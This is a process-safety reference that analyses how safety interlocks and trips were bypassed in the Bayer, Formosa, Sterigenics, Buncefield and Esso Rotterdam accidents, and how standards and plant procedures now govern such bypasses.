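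The treater burst at 10:33 p.m. with the energy of about 17 pounds of TNT. It tore loose and flew into the production unit, and the solvent fed a fire that lasted more than four hours. One field operator died at the scene, and the other died of his burns 41 days later. The eight injured were six volunteer firefighters and two contractors, whom doctors treated for possible chemical exposure. Officials told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors for about three hours.

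### What the interlocks would have prevented

The Board called the temperature and flow interlocks the most important protection against too much methomyl in the treater. It concluded that bypassing the safety interlocks led directly to the runaway reaction and the explosion. Its formal list of five causes omits the interlocks, but it includes feeding the treater before the solvent was in place and hot, which the interlocks were meant to prevent.

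Either interlock would have kept the feed valve shut at 4:00 a.m., because the treater was far too cold and the circulation pump was off. The pump stayed off for another 14 hours, during which almost all of the first 1,300 gallons entered the treater. To satisfy the interlocks, the crew would have had to add solvent and heat it, and they would probably have found the closed steam valve while doing so.

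Working interlocks would not have corrected the concentration of methomyl in the residue. Nothing on the feed line measured it, and operators had no way to take a sample there. Once the treater was hot, the interlocks would have allowed in residue with nearly twice the usual amount of methomyl. But at 1.5 gallons a minute, most of the methomyl would probably have broken down as it arrived. An explosion like the one on 28 August needed a large amount of unreacted methomyl, which could hardly have accumulated in the treater at 135°C.

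The Board thought that a proper handover between shifts would also most likely have prevented the accident, since the day crew could have sampled the treater and found the methomyl. But someone would still have had to understand the result and stop the feed, whereas the interlocks would have kept the valve shut even though the whole crew misunderstood what was in the residue.

### The pressure to restart and the unfinished checks

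The operating staff said management had not set a deadline for restarting methomyl production. But the unit's importance was clear, because stocks of methomyl for making Larvin were running down while worldwide demand for Larvin was rising. The staff also told investigators that they looked forward to returning to their normal routine after the long shutdown. The Board concluded in its press release that pressure to resume production had led to a premature start.

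By the night of the accident, the crew was also under more immediate pressure, because they had used up fresh solvent faster than expected while trying to get crystals and needed to recover more to keep going. The treater was the last step in the recovery system, so the residue had nowhere to go if the treater wasn't taking it.

A recent reorganization had left nobody clearly in charge of deciding whether the unit was ready. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had replaced the supervisors who worked alongside each crew with self-directed teams. The team itself decided to start the methomyl unit. The technical adviser assigned to help had never run it. He had worked up to 17 hours a day before the accident and had already gone home that evening.

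Bayer carried out a pre-startup review, a check that a new or modified plant is ready to run, but the Board found it inadequate. For the new treater, the team filled in an eight-page checklist without directly involving operators or other specialists. They answered "yes" to a question about whether the operating procedures covered the changes, although nobody had updated the procedures for the new control system. They also marked equipment checks as complete even though one valve was missing and another was broken. They answered "no" to a question about whether the start-up had enough technical support, and named two people to deal with it but set no date.

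The crew then skipped a solvent-only test run of the treater that might have made up for these failures. The procedure called for this run both to check the equipment and to fill and heat the vessel. Operators said restricted solvent flow elsewhere in the unit had kept them from calibrating the instruments. No one could say who had decided to feed residue into an empty treater instead.

The new control system was not ready either. Engineers had not checked all its controls and instruments, and the operators did not have the overview screens they had asked for. Some quantities now appeared in different units, such as gallons instead of "percent full" for a vessel's level. Operators taped conversion charts to the console, but some charts were still missing. One operator told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing" about the solvent amounts.

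Management had decided that the operators didn't need full training on the methomyl controls, because they had used the same Siemens system to make Larvin since 2007. But the methomyl process was much harder to control. Practice at the console was optional. Many operators were working 60 to 70 hours a week before the start-up, and some reported 18-hour shifts. The Board could not determine whether fatigue had affected any particular decision.

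### Hurried operators or an unworkable procedure

Operators had bypassed the interlock in earlier start-ups because the heater was too weak, so the rush to restart the unit in 2008 doesn't explain the habit. News reports still often made haste the main explanation. Claims Journal (2011), an insurance-industry news site, described workers who made critical mistakes as they rushed to restart the unit, which is a fair description of much of that week.

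Others thought the procedure itself was unworkable. Simpson's *When Workarounds Backfire* described workers who bypassed the interlocks to compensate for an undersized heater. The Board had gone further in 2009, stating that the heater required operators to depart from written procedures. If the solvent could never reach 135°C, nobody could have started the treater by following the written procedure.

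The final report supports a weaker version of this. The Board relied on operators' statements about what the heater could do. It found that some operators bypassed the interlocks, but not that every start-up required a bypass. Even if the heater always stopped at 130°C, that would explain only opening the valve a few degrees early, with the treater full of hot solvent. On 28 August nobody had tried to heat any solvent before the feed began, so the heater's limit had not yet become a problem.

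The press release called the omission of the solvent inadvertent, and the Board's analysis of causes offers a plausible reason for it. In an ordinary start-up, the treater still held liquid from the previous run. The new treater was empty, and a crew following its usual routine might not have allowed for that. The operators also believed the residue contained little or no methomyl, so they probably saw little danger in putting it into a cold vessel.

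A working temperature interlock would have kept the residue out of the cold treater, even with the unit's faulty valves, poor training and tired operators. The bypass was therefore a cause of the accident. Before Human Error, a newsletter about industrial accidents, presents the operators' departures from procedure as the "last visible symptom" of a unit that was never ready to run. It is right that retraining the crew would have left most of the causes in place, but it wrongly states that Bayer skipped the pre-startup review. The Board found that Bayer did the review, but did it badly.

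The most convincing explanation is that operators had come to see the interlock as an obstacle because of the heater, and the disorderly restart then led them to make a much more serious mistake than starting five degrees early. The interlock that would have caught this mistake was already off.

### The methyl isocyanate tank

A tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), an ingredient of methomyl, stood about 70 feet from the treater. An MIC leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The tank at Institute held about 13,700 pounds that night. A frame hung with steel mesh surrounded the tank to stop flying debris and shield it from fire.

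Debris hit the mesh but did not damage the tank, and the treater flew the other way. The Board modelled what might have happened if the treater had flown towards the tank. The mesh could have withstood the blast, but the frame's designers had allowed only for wind and the weight of the mesh. If the treater had struck near the top, it might have pushed the frame into a vent pipe and released MIC into the air. The Board cautiously ignored other structures that might have slowed or deflected the treater, and assumed that any contact with the pipe would cause a leak.

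A leak would also have been hard to detect. The MIC monitor in the methomyl unit had been faulty since May and was out of service. Bayer's emergency staff did not know this and took the lack of an alarm as evidence that no MIC was escaping. The Board could not establish whether any MIC had escaped from broken pipes.

During the investigation, Bayer claimed that many of its documents contained security information that the Board could not release. The company's president later admitted to Congress that it did this partly to prevent a public debate about MIC. Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making, storing and using MIC at Institute.

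### The Board's recommendations

In the recommendation that dealt most directly with the bypass, the Board asked Bayer to check every assumption in its hazard studies and to examine what would happen if someone intentionally bypassed a safeguard. If Bayer had done this in 2005, the study team would have had to ask what protected the treater with the temperature interlock off. The team would have found only the written procedure, a few laboratory samples and a relief system too small for a runaway reaction.

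The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked the Institute plant to make sure its procedures covered every kind of operation, including start-up after major maintenance. It asked the plant to commission an independent study of its control rooms, covering fatigue, training and how well operators could use the controls. Bayer had the study done and reported that it had resolved all the resulting recommendations. The Board accepted this in April 2013, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

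The Board also made recommendations about outside supervision. Federal safety inspectors had cited Bayer in 2005 for deficiencies in its hazard studies, and the company had certified that it had corrected them, but the inspectors did not go back to check. After the explosion, the Board found that some of the corrections were inadequate, and it asked the federal workplace safety agency to inspect plants that had submitted such certificates. It also urged local health officials to set up their own inspection programme, funded by fees from the chemical plants.

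## Formosa, Sterigenics, Buncefield and a Dutch refinery: how safeguards on bypassing failed

Bayer protected its temperature interlock with a password, but supervisors left the login open. Other plants have relied on a supervisor's permission, a padlock or a timer to control bypasses, and those controls have failed too. At a plastics plant in Illinois, an operator connected an air hose to bypass a safeguard without asking anyone. At a sterilization plant in California, a supervisor gave out a password because he misunderstood the process. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a switch did not work because its padlock was missing. At a refinery in Rotterdam, operators got around a timer by using an older switch.

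### Formosa Plastics, 2004: an air hose on the wrong reactor

On the night of 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, a flammable carcinogen, in heated, pressurized reactors. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), an operator probably went to the wrong reactor and emptied it onto the floor.

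Two operators looked after each reactor. One stayed on the upper floor, where the gauges and reaction controls were. The other cleaned the reactors between batches. He washed the PVC off the walls through a hatch at the top, then went down to the lower floor and opened the bottom valve and a drain valve to let the water out.

An interlock kept the bottom valve shut whenever the pressure in the reactor was above 10 psi. This didn't affect cleaning, because a reactor open at the top holds no pressure, but it interfered with an emergency procedure. The PVC reaction gives off heat, and if the pressure rose too far, the reactor would vent vinyl chloride into the open air. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, wanted operators to avoid such a release, which it would have to report to regulators, by connecting the reactor to an empty one through the bottom valve. The pressure would be well above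 10 psi by then, so the interlock would keep the valve shut.

Borden therefore put quick-connect fittings on the air hoses that worked the valve. An operator could disconnect the valve from its controller, attach an emergency air hose and force it open. The procedure required a supervisor's permission, but the supervisor did not have to be there. Anyone could use the hose, and the control panels did not show that it had been used.

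At about 10:30 p.m., the cleaning operator was working on reactor D306 while reactor D310 was making PVC at about 70 psi. The reactors stood in groups of four, and these two were in the same position in their groups. The Board concluded that the operator washed D306, went downstairs and walked to D310 by mistake. The interlock kept D310's valve shut, as it should have. He probably thought the valve was broken and used the air hose to open it.

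He died in the explosion, so the Board reconstructed his actions from the wreckage. The pressure washer was still inside D306 and that reactor's drain valve was closed, so his next job was to empty D306. D310 was empty, with its bottom and drain valves open and the emergency hose attached. Mistaking D310 for D306 explains all of this, although it can't be proved.

About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. The shift supervisor saw material spraying from D310 and a foaming mixture about a foot and a half deep on the floor. Two operators upstairs tried to relieve the pressure in the reactor to slow the leak. The supervisor later said that the cleaning operator had bypassed the interlock without asking permission or telling anyone, so the two operators probably thought some equipment had failed. They stayed at the controls and died when the cloud exploded, at most five minutes after the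 release began. The authorities evacuated about 150 residents, and Formosa had not rebuilt the plant when the Board published its report three years later.

The bypass was deliberate, unauthorized and invisible to everyone else, but the operator almost certainly believed he was draining dirty water. A rule requiring permission works poorly against this kind of mistake because a person who sees no danger has little reason to ask for it.

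Asking was also inconvenient, because operators at Illiopolis did not normally carry radios and the cleaning operator would have had to climb the stairs to check the reactor's status. Under Borden, each area had a group leader who knew when bypassing the interlock was acceptable and could usually get the shift supervisor's permission. Formosa abolished these jobs on the day it took over in 2002, which left one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

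The danger had been known for more than a decade. In 1992 a Borden team studying the process's hazards recommended that a supervisor watch every interlock bypass in person, and that the plant replace the air hose with a system that required a supervisor's key. Borden did neither. In 1999 another team considered what would happen if someone mistakenly transferred the contents of a running reactor, which had already happened at least once. The team expected severe consequences but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as adequate protection.

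In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which did not ignite. The plant then locked its drain valves and gave only supervisors the keys. Managers at Formosa's Illiopolis plant heard about the accident but changed nothing, because their valves, unlike the one in Baton Rouge, had an interlock, and they overlooked how easily an operator could bypass it.

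About two months before the fatal explosion, an operator at Illiopolis used the air hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank, which vented vinyl chloride outdoors. The plant retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April 2004 for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but still hadn't agreed on a design when D310 exploded 22 days after the deadline. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* faults the company for acting too slowly once it knew the interlock needed more protection.

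The ignored recommendations came from the 1992 hazard study. AIChE, in a list of bypass accidents, also blames the plant for responding slowly, but describes the recommendations as findings from earlier audits. Formosa reviewed the plant's safety programmes before buying it, but none of the review's 39 regulatory findings or 30 other observations concerned the causes of the explosion.

The Board thought that a site-wide bypass policy, together with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the accident. A lock would at least have made the operator find someone with a key, who might have asked which reactor he was at. But locks did not prevent an accident at Formosa's plant in Delaware City in May 2005. Each bottom valve there had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and the other for the control-room operator. The control-room operator handed over the second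 key without leaving the control room, as the policy required. The cleaning operator then took both keys to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second key added little protection because the person who held it never saw which valve it opened.

### Sterigenics, 2004: a password from someone who misunderstood the process

On 19 August 2004, four months after the Illiopolis explosion, technicians at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, asked their supervisor for permission to skip the last steps of a test. The supervisor agreed, and the chamber they were testing exploded soon afterwards.

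The plant sterilized syringes, catheters and other medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that burns at any concentration above 2.6 per cent, even when no air is present. Operators loaded the products into a large steel chamber, and a computer ran the cycle. It filled the chamber with about 40 per cent ethylene oxide, left the gas there long enough to kill microbes and then pumped 55 to 60 per cent of it out to a scrubber, which removed the gas without a flame. To remove most of the rest, the computer ran gas washes, in which it repeatedly let in nitrogen or air and pumped the chamber out again.

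After the washes, an operator opened the chamber door about six inches, which automatically opened a duct at the back. The duct carried the last traces of gas to an oxidizer, a device heated by an open flame, which destroyed them to meet California's air-pollution rules. If anyone opened the door before the washes, the duct would carry explosive gas straight to the flame.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), the computer reported a fault in the gas supply to Chamber 7 at about 1:30 a.m. The operators correctly aborted the cycle, which started the normal sequence for removing the gas. Later that morning two maintenance technicians ran tests and found nothing wrong. They finished with a calibration cycle that used 125 pounds of ethylene oxide.

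This cycle also injected the gas normally. The technicians were eager to return the chamber to service and asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the washes. The chamber held no products, and they thought the first evacuation had removed the dangerous gas. The supervisor agreed and gave one of them the password, which the technician typed into the computer.

When the technician opened the door a few minutes later, the chamber still held about 50 pounds of ethylene oxide, the amount that would remain if a single evacuation had removed 60 per cent of 125 pounds. Gas alarms sounded as some of it leaked into the building, but too late for anyone to shut down the oxidizer. The gas ignited in the oxidizer, and the flame travelled back through the duct to the chamber.

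The explosion tore off both chamber doors, each weighing more than 4,000 pounds, and threw one of them about 75 feet. Flying glass cut four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked around the chambers during a shift, but by luck none were there. The explosion disrupted the plant for nine months. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006) lists the untreated control-room windows among the causes of the explosion and injuries.

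The supervisor did not know how much gas the first evacuation left behind. Like the technicians, he thought the washes only removed gas that the products had absorbed, so a chamber with no products in it didn't need them. Most of their colleagues would have thought the same. Of the ten employees the Board interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew that washes were essential even without products in the chamber.

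The plant's training materials warned that skipping the washes could cause an explosion. In a 1997 training session, someone from the company's head office told operators that the first evacuation removed only 60 per cent of the gas and that washes were always necessary. But the session did not cover empty chambers, and the supervisor had not yet joined the plant. Maintenance staff had no training programme for their own jobs. Senior managers assumed that the supervisor knew enough to make such decisions. He had the password because he needed it for maintenance.

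The bypass at Sterigenics was therefore deliberate, approved and known to everyone involved. The plant's training materials said that only managers could change a cycle, so the supervisor probably should not have had the authority to approve it. But enforcing that rule more strictly would have helped only if the request had gone to someone who understood the washes. The supervisor shared the technicians' mistake, so asking him added no protection.

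Workers also had no way to measure how much ethylene oxide remained in the chamber before they opened the door. The chamber's sensors measured pressure, which showed only whether the computer had injected about the right amount of gas. AIChE blames the accident on poor training of the approver and a lack of compensating measures. A gas reading from inside the chamber would have been an obvious compensating measure. A hazard study had recommended a gas monitor in 1996, mainly to keep the oxidizer from overheating, but managers told the Board that they had not installed one because no accurate and safe monitor existed.

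Engineers had designed the ventilation to mix each part of chamber exhaust with four parts of much cleaner air, and thought this made an explosion at the oxidizer impossible. But the Board estimated that the chamber held about 18 per cent ethylene oxide. Diluted to a fifth, that is about 3.6 per cent, still above the 2.6 per cent at which ethylene oxide burns. The ventilation could dilute the gas enough in small upsets, but not when a cycle had skipped its washes.

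Griffith Micro Science, which built the plant, had also had a warning. In 1997 an operator at its plant in nearby Vernon opened the wrong chamber mid-cycle, and the gas exploded in the oxidizer. Griffith told the Ontario staff but decided that the same accident couldn't happen there because the Ontario chambers were automated and couldn't be opened during a cycle. The managers at Illiopolis had made the same mistake about Baton Rouge. Both groups pointed to an automatic protection that the other plant lacked, without asking how their own staff could bypass it.

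The plant's first hazard study, in 1993, covered the case of a door opening with gas inside and listed the consequence as "no effect", because the computer would prevent the opening. After the explosion, California's workplace safety agency fined Sterigenics $36,000 for failing to follow operating procedures and to train its staff. The company was still appealing in September 2005.

### Buncefield, 2005: a switch that nobody meant to disable

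Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. A cloud of vapour spread across the site and exploded, and the fire burned for days. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

The tank had two defences against overfilling. The first was a level gauge with alarms, but the gauge stuck while the tank was filling, so the control room saw a steady level as the petrol rose. The second was the independent high-level switch near the top of the tank, which did not rely on the gauge and should have sounded an alarm and shut off the incoming petrol.

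The switch had a test lever. A technician could move the lever to simulate a full tank, check that the alarm sounded and then return the lever to its working position, where a padlock held it. Without the padlock, the lever could settle in a position where the switch did not respond to rising petrol. The padlock looked like a way to prevent tampering, and the people who fitted and maintained the switch left it off because they did not understand that the switch needed it to work.

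AIChE calls this an inadvertent bypass and blames insufficient maintenance training and procedures that were not updated when the safety device changed. It is closer to a hidden fault than to the bypasses at Illiopolis and Ontario, because nobody had decided to remove the protection and so there was nothing to authorize or log.

In normal operation a disabled switch looked the same as a working one, because petrol was never supposed to reach it. A test could also mislead, because the alarm sounding when the technician moved the lever did not show that the switch would still work after he let go. A working switch would almost certainly have prevented the overflow, since it was there to stop the flow when the gauge failed. A lever that returned to its working position by itself would have avoided the problem without anyone having to know what the padlock was for.

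### The Esso refinery in Rotterdam, 2017: a timer beside an untimed switch

On 21 August 2017 a tube burst in a furnace at ExxonMobil's Esso refinery in Rotterdam. The Dutch public prosecution service's statement of facts, *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023), puts the release at just over 109 tonnes of liquid, mostly toluene and xylenes. Most of it burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was shut for about a year.

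The furnace had the kind of low-flow trip described at the start of this reference, and operators sometimes bypassed it to get the furnace started. AIChE's *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (2025) reports that the company had recognized this danger several years earlier and programmed a timer to cancel the bypass after five minutes of low flow, to keep the burners from running for long without liquid in the tubes.

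But the company left the old bypass switches, which had no timer, in place beside the furnaces, so the new five-minute limit applied only to people who chose the timed bypass. Operators thought five minutes was too short and kept using the old switches without following the company's procedure for managing bypasses.

*Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (2019), by the control-room design consultancy Human Factors Engineering, summarizes the timeline in ExxonMobil's public report of December 2017. At 7:30 p.m. a short circuit stopped a compressor and caused a voltage dip, which stopped the fan of a boiler that recovered heat from the unit's six furnaces. Safety valves opened to send the furnace gases up the stack instead. An operator, unable to find out why they had opened, managed to close them at 7:46. The pressure then rose, and all six furnaces tripped.

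The control-room operator and the shift team leader decided to restart the furnaces at once, because otherwise the whole unit would have had to shut down. They restarted three at 7:50 and two more at 8:09, including F-1001, which later burned. At 8:15 a warning showed that the pump feeding F-1001 was overloaded. The pump stopped at 8:25, and the low-flow trip shut the furnace down as designed.

Someone bypassed the trip at the local panel at 8:29, and the crew relit the burners a minute later. The tubes overheated, and the crew detected a fire at 9:22.

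*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022), a summary that draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, differs on one point. It has the pump stopping at 8:05, before the first restart of F-1001. The other account's later time fits better with the overload warning at 8:15. In both accounts, the crew bypassed the trip and restarted the burners at about 8:30.

The crew assumed the flow meters were faulty, according to ExxonMobil's report, so they may not have investigated why the furnace had tripped. The control-room operator also did not know that the spare pump was out for maintenance, and Human Factors Engineering suggests he may have expected it to take over automatically.

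The number of alarms made both mistakes easier to make. During the restart, about 250 went off every ten minutes, or one every two to three seconds. At times more than 60 in ten minutes had the highest priority, but the pump's overload warning did not. In its July 2019 report, the Dutch Safety Board agreed that operators were almost bound to miss something under these conditions, and it concluded that the installation's design was not inherently safe.

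The bypass was deliberate, and Marsh notes that the control-room operator acknowledged it, whereas at Illiopolis nobody else knew about the air hose. His knowing about it did not help, because he was also trying to restart the furnaces and had the same wrong idea of what was happening. The shift team leader had joined the decision to restart, but he was looking after other units from the same console and lost track of the restart as a whole.

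Openbaar Ministerie faulted Esso for using bypasses that were not permitted and for restarting the furnace before anyone had fixed and started the pump. The written procedures would have led the crew to shut down the whole unit. Human Factors Engineering suggests they may have chosen otherwise because of the cost of a shutdown and the pride operators usually take in keeping a plant running. These motives are plausible, but the consultancy was drawing on its general experience and had not taken part in the investigations.

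The timed bypass would very probably have prevented the fire. If the crew had used it at 8:29, it would have expired at about 8:35, and the trip would have cut off the gas about 47 minutes before anyone detected the fire. The trip would have done so even if everyone in the control room still believed the flow meters were wrong.

Marsh takes the stricter view that nobody should disable a safety-critical trip except for maintenance or testing, however inconvenient the trip is. AIChE accepts that crews occasionally need a bypass, including during start-up, but wants a time limit that allows them to finish the job and is short enough to prevent an accident. AIChE's view suits a furnace that can't start with its normal trip active. A complete ban could push operators back to using the kind of informal bypass switch that caused the trouble at Rotterdam.

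After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough after all. They also changed every untimed bypass switch to require a supervisor's key. A similar study when the company introduced the timers might have persuaded the operators that five minutes was enough, or revealed what was slowing them down. Removing the old switches at the same time would have enforced the limit even if the operators disagreed with it.

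## What the accidents share, and the rules that now govern bypassing

The crew at the Rotterdam refinery broke company rules when they bypassed the furnace trip, but people in some of the other accidents had permission for what they did. The lost protections also differed in how much they mattered. The table includes Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine could power the pumps as it slowed down.

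| Accident and protection | Route of defeat | Reason | Permission | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, emergency core cooling | Bypass | Test plan called for it | Yes | No |
| Chernobyl, trip on loss of both turbines | Bypass | To allow a repeat of the test | Rules allowed it at low power | Doubtful |
| Chernobyl, minimum reactivity margin | Written shutdown limit ignored | Test schedule | Nobody could give it | Probably, with an early enough shutdown |
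| Three Mile Island, high-pressure injection | Override | Misread water level | Training and procedures pointed that way | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, emergency feedwater | Closed valves | Left shut after a test, or shut by mistake | For the test only | No significant effect |
| Three Mile Island, limit on drain-pipe temperature | Written limit ignored | Pipe had long run hot | No | Presumably |
| Bayer, temperature interlock | Bypass | Heater too weak | Supervisors left logins open | Yes |
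| Bayer, flow interlock | Bypass | New control system, then nobody restored it | Unclear | Yes |
| Formosa, bottom-valve interlock | Bypass by air hose | Operator at the wrong reactor | No | Yes |
| Sterigenics, gas washes | Bypass by password | Eagerness to return the chamber to service | Yes, from a supervisor who misunderstood the process | Yes |
| Buncefield, high-level switch | Hidden fault | Nobody knew what the padlock was for | Nobody thought to ask | Almost certainly |
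| Rotterdam, low-flow trip | Bypass by untimed switch | Quick restart, and flow meters the crew thought faulty | No, though the control room knew | Very probably |

The IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group concluded in 1992 that shutting off Chernobyl's emergency cooling for the test had not affected the accident. The crew had also bypassed a trip that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. Because of a design fault, inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power when few of them were already in the core. An active turbine trip might therefore only have brought the explosion forward by less than a minute, because it would have inserted the same rods that set off the power surge. The low reactivity margin (the control-rod worth still in the core) was more serious. It had fallen well below the level at which the rules required a shutdown, but no automatic trip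 enforced that limit.

Whether a bypass was approved is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Chernobyl's operators had approval to shut off the emergency cooling, and doing so made no difference to the accident. The technicians at Sterigenics had a supervisor's approval for their bypass, and their chamber exploded minutes later. An audit limited to unapproved bypasses would have missed the one at Sterigenics.

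Disabled protection can also be a distraction, as the closed feedwater valves were at Three Mile Island. Investigators are right to record such lapses, because they show how people ran the plant, but counting every one as a cause would overstate the role of bypassing.

In most of the harmful cases, the people involved were wrong about some basic fact, such as how much water was in a reactor, how much methomyl was in a residue or which reactor they were standing at. Production pressure was also common, but it doesn't explain the missing padlock at Buncefield or the decision to cut back cooling at Three Mile Island.

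### Why a short bypass can cancel a good trip

Suppose a trip fails on a fraction *p* of demands while it is in service, and a fraction *b* of demands arrive while someone has bypassed it. The trip misses all the demands that arrive during a bypass and a fraction *p* of the others, so its overall failure fraction is:

(1 − *b*)*p* + *b*

A trip that fails once in 100 demands cuts the risk 100-fold if nobody bypasses it. If 5 per cent of demands arrive during a bypass, the overall failure fraction is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.0595, so the trip cuts the risk only about 17-fold.

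A more reliable trip would hardly help. If the company installed one that failed once in 1,000 demands, the overall probability of failure on demand, including bypasses, would fall to about 0.051, which is a 20-fold reduction in risk compared with having no trip. Halving the share of demands that arrive during a bypass would help much more, raising that reduction to about 29-fold even with the original trip.

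The fraction *b* is the share of demands that arrive while the trip is bypassed, which can be much larger than the share of hours it spends bypassed. Suppose a furnace spends 2 per cent of the year, about a week, starting up with its trip bypassed, and half of the year's demands arrive in that week. The plant's records would show the trip in service 98 per cent of the time, but the failure fraction would be 0.505 and the trip would only about halve the risk.

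Demands cluster like this because a start-up takes temperatures, pressures and flows through ranges that the plant normally avoids. The crew also carries out steps it rarely practises, often with equipment that has just been repaired, as Bayer's crew did. The trip may prevent the start-up from continuing, which gives the crew a reason to bypass it when a demand is more likely. A test can likewise put the plant into an unusual state and require someone to suspend the protection that would end the test.

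False trips make the clustering worse. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that frequent false trips force a plant to restart more often, and describes restarting as a more dangerous way of operating. False trips also put operators under pressure to resume before the fault is fully resolved. They weaken the belief that a trip is responding to a real problem, because if nine trips in ten are false, a crew that dismisses every trip will usually be right.

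The formula fits some of the accidents less well because it treats a bypass and a demand as independent events that overlap by chance. At Formosa, the operator attached the air hose in response to the demand, because the interlock was holding the valve shut. An override also follows a protective action, so it coincides with a demand whenever that action was necessary. Limiting the hours of bypass does little in such cases, because the result depends on how often people are right when they judge a protective action to be unnecessary.

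Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, uses similar arithmetic to limit a one-time bypass. Its method allows the failure probability to rise to at most 3.16 times its stated value, or half a step on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. For a trip with *p* = 0.01, about 2.2 per cent of demands could then arrive during a bypass, which is about eight days in a year if demands are spread evenly. Eight days would be far too long during a start-up, when a demand is much more likely. The consultancy reserves the method for cases of strong need.

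### Who may grant a bypass, and for how long

The surest way to reduce the bypass fraction is to make bypasses unnecessary. AIChE recommends choosing safeguards that crews don't normally have to bypass during start-up. Where that is impossible, it suggests having the control system suspend the trip automatically once certain conditions hold and return it to full operation on a timer, so the operator doesn't have to remember to restore it.

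For the remaining bypasses, IEC's process-industry standard sets the main requirements. *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, Elliott's paper for the equipment supplier Schneider Electric, reproduces many of them. A plant may keep running with a protective device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. Keys or passwords, together with effective management controls, must prevent unauthorised use.

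The reference to management controls matters, since both Bayer and Sterigenics had passwords that failed to prevent a dangerous bypass.

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes how Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, put such requirements into practice. Staff fill in a form that records the device, the reason for the bypass and the compensating measures. A supervisor signs the form, and it stays at the control console while the bypass is active. Crews also record the bypass in their shift books and tell the next shift. After 60 hours, or five shifts, they need either authorisation to extend the bypass or a longer-term plan that gives equivalent protection.

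Port Arthur's procedure also addresses mistaken beliefs about the plant. Operators may not assume that an instrument is faulty just because it has been unreliable before, but must first confirm the fault from other signs. They may never bypass the trip if they don't know the cause of an upset. At Rotterdam, a similar rule would have required the crew to find evidence that the flow meters were wrong, and checking the pump would have shown that it had stopped.

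As an example of a compensating measure, Deshpande says that operators who bypass the high-level trip on a petrol tank should compare the change in level with the rate at which petrol is flowing in. At Buncefield this comparison would have exposed the stuck gauge, because the level reading stayed still while the tank filled. But nobody there knew that the independent switch was disabled, so nobody had a reason to add the check.

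Port Arthur makes an exception for start-up. If an active trip is preventing the plant from starting, staff can bypass it without the risk-assessment form and must remove the bypass once the readings are stable. Deshpande reasons that the trip has already acted and that start-up procedures provide closer monitoring. The exception is sensible if the procedure replaces the missing protection. But it also removes a separate check when the trip is most likely to be needed, and Bayer's procedure gave no protection once the crew stopped following it.

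The rules on time limits also vary. IEC's standard requires operators to know the maximum time a device can stay bypassed, and the consultancy Kenexis stresses in *IEC 61511, Clause 11.8.4 to 11.8.6* that a bypass cannot last forever. But in the text that Elliott reproduces, automatic time limits are only something designers can consider. ONR goes further and wants the limit built into the equipment wherever practicable.

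The right length for a bypass depends on how quickly harm can develop. Port Arthur's 60 hours may suit a broken instrument on an otherwise steady plant, but at Rotterdam the fire started less than an hour after the bypass. AIChE's automatic timer would suit the Rotterdam furnace better, provided operators had no other switch to use instead.

Approval also takes time and attention. AIChE warns that time pressure or a complicated task can lead the person issuing permits to settle for "seems OK to proceed". It advises caution about issuing a permit while the plant is unstable, and recommends against using a bypass during other unusual process changes. It also recommends labelling equipment clearly so that people bypass only the intended device. A label could have helped the Formosa operator, though he had no reason to look for one if he was sure which reactor he was at.

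### Making a bypass visible

If only one person knows about a bypass, it can stay in place after that person's shift ends. *EHS Best Practice- Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018) recommends keeping a log of active bypasses and reviewing it weekly. These measures could have caught Bayer's forgotten flow interlock, but would not have caught the air hose at Formosa or the switch at Rotterdam, which both caused damage within minutes or hours.

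A control-room display is faster. The IEC standard requires the operator interface to show status information critical to keeping each protection working, which may include whether someone has bypassed it. ONR wants operators to know the current state of every bypass and any change in it. It also wants plants to make bypasses with permanent, purpose-built equipment instead of loose wires, because a wire clipped across a terminal may not appear on any screen.

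After Three Mile Island, the NRC's action plan recommended studying whether more plants needed displays of bypassed or inoperable safety systems, according to the agency's *Control Room Design*. The NRC thought such displays could prevent errors like leaving valves in the wrong position after maintenance or tests, which may be how the feedwater valves at Three Mile Island were left shut. NRC regulations for reactor designs now require automatic indication of bypassed or inoperable systems. However, the panel at Three Mile Island already had lights for those valves, and the crew missed them for eight minutes.

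Elliott argues that software handles bypasses better than traditional key switches because it records who applied each bypass and when. He is promoting his employer's product, but the record would be useful. A more questionable feature of the product can stop an operator from removing a bypass while the process is in a potential trip condition, to avoid an accidental shutdown. Low flow was such a condition on the Rotterdam furnace, so if the feature worked there as Elliott describes, it would have kept the trip off just when it was needed.

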